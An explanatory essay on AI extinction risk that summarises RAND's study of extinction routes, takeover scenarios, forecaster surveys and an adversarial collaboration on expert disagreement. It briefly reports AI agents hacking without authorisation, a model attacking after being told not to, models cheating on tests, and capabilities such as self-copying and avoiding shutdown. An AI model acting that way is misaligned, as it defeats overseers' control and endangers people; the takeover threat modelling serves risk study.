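A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would happen to them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that populations are scattered and live in very different conditions, so a process that wrecked every major institution would need another mechanism to kill the last survivors. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, looked for ways AI could kill everyone. They found that causing extinction would be very hard, but they could not rule it out.

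### How few survivors would be too few

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez considers whether people would die out within about a generation of a worldwide collapse. She thinks this exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity had died, very unlikely if 90% had died and the climate had cooled sharply, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% had died. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

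Rodriguez thinks survivors could live at first on what remained in shops and warehouses, which might last between a year and a decade. One to two billion people probably already live by subsistence farming. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people, and she notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. Many city dwellers might do as badly, though people like the Inuit would have a much better chance.

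Extinction is also less likely if survivors live in separate groups that don't all face the same threats. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If a single cause decides the fate of every group, the chance is 99%. Droughts and local epidemics affect different groups fairly independently, but an AI that hunted for survivors would threaten every group at once. It could therefore be much more likely to cause extinction than a natural disaster with the same initial death toll.

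Surviving a catastrophe is also easier than rebuilding permanently. In the simulations in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), civilisations that recovered only weakly soon exhausted their remaining resources and went through three cycles of collapse and recovery within 1,000 years. Slower resource use and stronger recoveries prevented collapse entirely. A simulation can't predict what real survivors would do, but each new collapse would bring another risk of extinction. Rodriguez's estimates don't cover these later disasters.

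### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

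Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if every one of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Engineered disease.** The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too.
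- **Deliberate change to the climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live. Mass production of far more powerful greenhouse gases might not.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's conclusion that the climate scenario is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear what AI would contribute to the scenario.

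The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

These findings are less reassuring than the claim that AI probably can't kill everyone, because the study clearly ruled out only the nuclear route. The word "conclusively" in the hypothesis also sets a high bar, since a route could carry a substantial risk even if no one could prove it would work. The study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult to cause, but it doesn't give a probability. Vermeer's team was sceptical that such figures help policymakers.

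### Combined threats and a takeover that comes first

Examining threats one at a time can obscure their combined effect. Suppose one disaster leaves 0.1% of 8 billion people alive, or 8 million. Rodriguez estimates that humanity would probably survive that. If a second disaster also spares only 0.1%, 8,000 people remain, and extinction becomes more likely than not. A second disaster that struck at random would probably kill a smaller share, because the survivors of the first would tend to be the most isolated people, but an adversary could target them. RAND's team also noted that a capable adversary might use several methods together, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

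The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, makes a more basic objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. Taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. This leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion and the German army already on Dutch soil, but conquerors do usually stop long before they have killed everyone. The Netherlands also regained its freedom five years later because other countries were still fighting, whereas nobody would be left to help after a worldwide takeover.

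Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also found control much more likely than extinction. He looked at past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. He calls this a rough exercise that required many subjective judgements.

The Observatory's argument assumes that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. If it did, killing everyone would no longer be difficult, and extinction would depend on whether the AI had any reason to cause it or avoid it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years and would kill about half of all living people on average. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. RAND did not examine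 this route, which does not require an AI that aims to cause extinction.

Greenblatt thinks sparing people would delay such an AI's expansion very little, probably by less than a month, which is why his figure is not higher. He gives about an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight motive to spare them. A commenter on his notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%, reasoning that developers who had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. No experiment has measured what an AI would do with total power, so both figures are guesses. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back instead of passively letting factories displace them.

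A superintelligence might also find a method that nobody has listed. One of the commenters defending RAND replies that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming a strategy the study missed. This is a fair demand, since nobody can test a method that has no description, and critics could raise the same objection to any study. But a careful list of threats from 1900 would have missed nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, two of RAND's three routes, so it is sensible to leave some probability for unknown methods. How much depends largely on how far beyond human science one expects a superintelligence to get, which RAND's study could not settle.

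### What forecasters expect after a catastrophe

Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for global catastrophe in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a rough idea of how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The figures below come from Hadshar. The top scorers are the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' forecasts.

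| Forecasters | Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5 people) | AI | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | AI | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to kill everyone. That makes sense if a nuclear war would end when the missiles ran out, whereas an AI could keep killing people. Some forecasters doubted that an AI would do so, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that it would have little reason to put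 in the great effort needed to kill them.

However, a ratio of medians is not the median forecaster's opinion of what follows a catastrophe, because different people can be in the middle on each question. Three invented forecasters show how misleading the ratio can be:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4% | 3% | 75% |
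| B | 12% | 0.1% | About 1% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The medians are 12% and 3%, the same as the AI experts', and their ratio is 25%, but none of the three thinks the chance that a catastrophe would become extinction is close to 25%.

The definitions are also mismatched, because a catastrophe had to unfold within five years but extinction could happen more slowly. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* describes a future in which people lose control without noticing and "gradually dwindle in number over the course of a generation". If they dwindled mainly because they had few children, humanity could die out without meeting the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Conversely, because of the 2100 deadline, a catastrophe in 2095 would count as extinction only if the survivors died out within five years.

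Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking each forecaster directly how likely extinction would be after an AI catastrophe. Until someone does, the ratios are only a rough guide.

People often fail to distinguish catastrophe from extinction in public debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome" alongside other people's P(doom). If a quarter of such outcomes ended in extinction, his estimate would imply a roughly 2.5–6% chance of extinction.

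### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all future human lives.

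With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. But if the survivors of the first war rebuilt, and their descendants averaged 10 million births a year for a million years, 10 trillion more people would live. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that Parfit's view makes research on recovery very important in practice. If the survivors could never rebuild, the first war would also destroy much of what Parfit wanted to preserve.

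One reply is that people who are never born aren't harmed by missing out on life. On that view, the second war is worse mainly because it kills 80 million more people, who also lose the projects and communities they hoped would outlast them. Another reply is that humanity's future might do more harm than good. The online discussion *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* raises the worry that humans might oppress or wipe out alien civilisations, with European colonialism as a precedent. That possibility is a reason to be less sure that a long future would be good, but a weak reason to be indifferent to extinction, because survivors could still behave better.

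Permanent disempowerment is harder to place in Parfit's comparison.

| | Catastrophe with recovery | Permanent disempowerment | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | Possibly billions | Possibly none | Everyone |
| Later generations | Fewer at first, then perhaps many | Perhaps many, and perhaps comfortable | None |
| Who shapes the future | People | AI systems or a small group | No humans |

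Someone who cares mainly about the number of good lives might prefer comfortable disempowerment to a catastrophe that killed billions, while someone who cares mainly about self-government might prefer the catastrophe, provided people recovered. Extinction is worse than both on most views, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that someone who thought other successors could carry on humanity's future would have to judge it differently.

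### Whether the difference should change policy

Greenblatt thinks the exact chance of extinction after a takeover should make little difference to what people do. Whether it is 10% or 90%, a takeover would disempower people, and preventing the takeover would prevent both disempowerment and extinction.

The difference between catastrophe and extinction matters more to people who prepare for disasters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 12% and a quarter of catastrophes end in extinction, so the risk of extinction by this route is 3%. Halving either number cuts that risk to 1.5%. Preventing catastrophes also saves the people who would have died in them, so it is better than keeping catastrophes from ending in extinction if the two cost the same. Food reserves and protected refuges might still be worth having because they would help after many kinds of disaster, though they would do almost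 nothing about gradual disempowerment. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct, but some of those efforts make extinction less likely.

Vermeer recommends several measures that would help against a catastrophe whether or not AI caused it: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. He opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits in order to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. RAND's findings give only limited support to his position on a shutdown, because they concern whether anyone would survive, and a disaster that spared a few million people could still justify very strict limits on AI.

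## Why experts disagree and what evidence could settle it

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views on AI to work out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly moved. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore probably explains little of the disagreement. The participants mainly differed in what they expected over the coming decades and in what they accepted as evidence.

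### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes its project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

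Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from governments and the public, which the sceptics had not caused.

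The two groups also disagreed about disasters that leave survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave a 1% chance.

The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap between them does not show how far apart experts are in general. Scholars in other fields who try adversarial collaboration don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those asked reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

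### Questions that would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers might shift people's estimates of the long-term risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was by about 2030 and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the same people should think if it did not. These are group medians:

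| Event | Chance it happens: concerned, sceptical | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes, if no | Sceptical group's risk estimate if yes, if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
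| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group is whether people it already trusts change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if alignment researchers became less worried. This may be reasonable rather than tribal, since people expect those whose judgement they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. But the same evidence may persuade one group and not the other.

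The METR question narrowed the disagreement between the groups more than any other, but only slightly. One sceptic, under the pseudonym Blake, put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if METR reported these abilities, because Yael would become more worried, and shrink to 19.2 if it did not. Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Waiting from spring 2023 to the end of 2030 for the answer would therefore be expected to close the gap by only about one point.

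One reason is that, to be consistent, a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Most of these questions remain open until about 2030, but events appear to have answered the mathematical one, about the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026 and helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had. According to the participants' own forecasts, it should hardly affect the dispute and should make the concerned group slightly less worried.

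The attack on Hugging Face does not meet the conditions of the METR question, because the agents did not copy themselves. It comes closer to another crux, whether developers would try to disable or destroy their own expensive model after it sought power. Unauthorised hacking counted as seeking power, but ending a test is not the same as disabling the model. One of the five alignment researchers, Nate Soares, still expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

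### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. It covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale, whether through misuse of AI or through AI itself. The median estimates were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
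| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. They imply that the concerned group saw about a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes and the sceptics about 30%. The concerned group expected the danger to come this century, while the sceptics thought it was spread over the whole period.

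Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and the list of outcomes mixes extinction with a society that survives but is miserable. Still, the answers show that many of the sceptics do not think AI is safe. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 can reasonably support less drastic measures now than someone who expects it in 2045, because they expect to have more time to learn.

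### Two ways to count the steps

The sceptics tended to say that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while the concerned participants tended to say that survival requires many things to go right. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 97%.

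Both calculations are easy to misuse, because anyone can lengthen a chain by splitting its steps, and the steps are rarely independent. For example, a company that ignores one warning will probably ignore the next. Which calculation someone chooses depends on what they consider normal. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

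The sceptics also wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Theories about new technology have often failed, but past records offer little guidance on something without precedent.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether experts disagree because many of them don't know the arguments about AI risk. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

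Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field's summary says that only 21% had "heard of" it, but the detailed results show that 63% had either never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

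The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the overall link between familiarity and concern was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

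The correlation may arise because reading the literature makes people worried, or because worried people seek it out. Joining a group of safety researchers could also lead people both to read the literature and to worry. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field conducted the survey. Their answers were very different from everyone else's, so they may account for much of the correlation.

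Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

The adversarial collaboration is a stronger test because its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views, though those views were already firm. At the Harvard event with Soares, most of the newcomers raised their estimates after about an hour. Knowledge may therefore matter most before people have made up their minds. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning AI experts to a full course on the subject and questioning them again a year later.

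### Speed of progress

Both groups in the collaboration thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few tasks would take much longer to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software.

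Forecasts of faster AI progress often depend on AI taking over AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers invited people who had worked on related subjects or whom others had recommended, and only 25 of 182 accepted, so the sample is not representative.

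Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company staff may know more about unreleased systems, but they also chose to work where people expect rapid progress. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, most often to avoid helping competitors. If they are right, outsiders may see the best evidence about the speed of progress only after a delay.

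Public evidence from 2026 supports experts who expect faster progress in software. METR measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI agents can complete. When one LEAP survey opened on 20 April, the record for tasks completed with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

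In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. These superforecasters are not the same panel as in 2022, but it is becoming less convincing to explain low estimates of extinction risk by an expectation of slow progress.

Agreeing on how fast AI will advance would not settle how dangerous it is. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of more dangerous systems to come.

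### Whether alignment methods carry over to stronger systems

MIRI expects methods that work on today's models to fail on a system powerful enough to defeat humanity, while Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep finding and correcting faults as systems improve. Several sceptics in the collaboration thought training on human data would give AIs human values, and that deceiving people would take effort and get an AI caught.

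The July 2026 incidents are some evidence against the more relaxed view, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after researchers explicitly told it not to. But UK AISI found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which casts doubt on the expectation that behaviour will steadily worsen. Neither result covers a system that could win a conflict with humanity, so the evidence concerns only whether methods carry over from one generation of models to the next.

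The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 8% if someone both built a capable language model that never described violence, whatever the input, and could explain theoretically why it never would. They thought such a model would show that researchers finally understood how these systems work, though few of them cared about violent text itself.

### Whether smaller disasters bring a timely response

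Optimists expect early accidents to frighten governments into action, while pessimists expect companies and countries to keep racing anyway, or expect the first serious failure to be too severe to recover from. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that LEAP's forecasters were divided on this.

Concerned participants in the collaboration were also unsure how two AI-caused disasters within three years would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. The first disaster would kill 10,000 people or do $1 billion in damage, and the second would be ten times as bad. Their starting estimate of the risk was 25%. Given the disasters, their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on the question. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Such disasters would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also make people act to reduce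 the risk.

The response in 2026 was mixed. The US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, and Anthropic later delayed a training run, but President Trump rejected a general slowdown. These events are weak evidence of what governments would do after thousands of deaths.

### How far institutions adapt

Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow adoption to give organisations time to build defences. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to adapt to AI in ways that leave people with less influence. In the collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, for reasons such as cost or coordinated decisions, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

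The events of 2026 gave some support to experts who worry about severe risks, and Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But UK AISI stopped its agents within an hour of noticing the problem. In the LEAP survey that began in April, 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public. People could make better decisions and still lose influence, so this optimism doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' concern about loss of influence.

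### Who bears the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the bar for taking an extreme risk seriously should be low, especially when leading scientists raise it. It criticises *Nature* for dismissing such warnings as fearmongering without having comparable expertise. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because weak evidence can justify investigating a danger without justifying a ban.

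*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing a single probability with two numbers. Suppose a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The known star supports a "belief" of 1/6 that a star will come up. Since as many as four sides could have stars, the "plausibility" is 4/6. Two people with the same evidence could report 17% and 67% if one counted only the known star and the other counted every possible star. Some of the disagreement about AI risk may arise in this way.

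People also split differently over the burden of proof than over the probabilities. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high. Evidence about the harm from a mistaken slowdown or a mistaken race could make one rule about who has to prove what look wiser, although no observation can refute such a rule.

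### Observations that would count against each side

The other four disagreements are easier to test.

| Question | Evidence against the more worried view | Evidence against the less worried view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of progress | AI does most of the research at leading companies for years, but progress does not accelerate | The computing power needed for a record score in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month |
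| Alignment methods | The same safety methods keep working on several generations of much stronger models in ordinary use | METR finds that a leading model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off |
| Response to disasters | A serious accident quickly leads the US and China to adopt binding rules, and companies obey them | A major harm event happens, and a year later developers are working as before |
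| Institutions | Governments automate heavily, and voters can still overturn what the AI systems recommend | An AI system changes the result of a democratic election without anyone telling it to |

One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a dangerous ability exists, but becoming confident that it is absent takes years. Even success on several generations of models would not test MIRI's claim about a much stronger system.

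Even a positive METR finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, so the combined evidence that arrives by 2030 could narrow the gap more than any single finding would.
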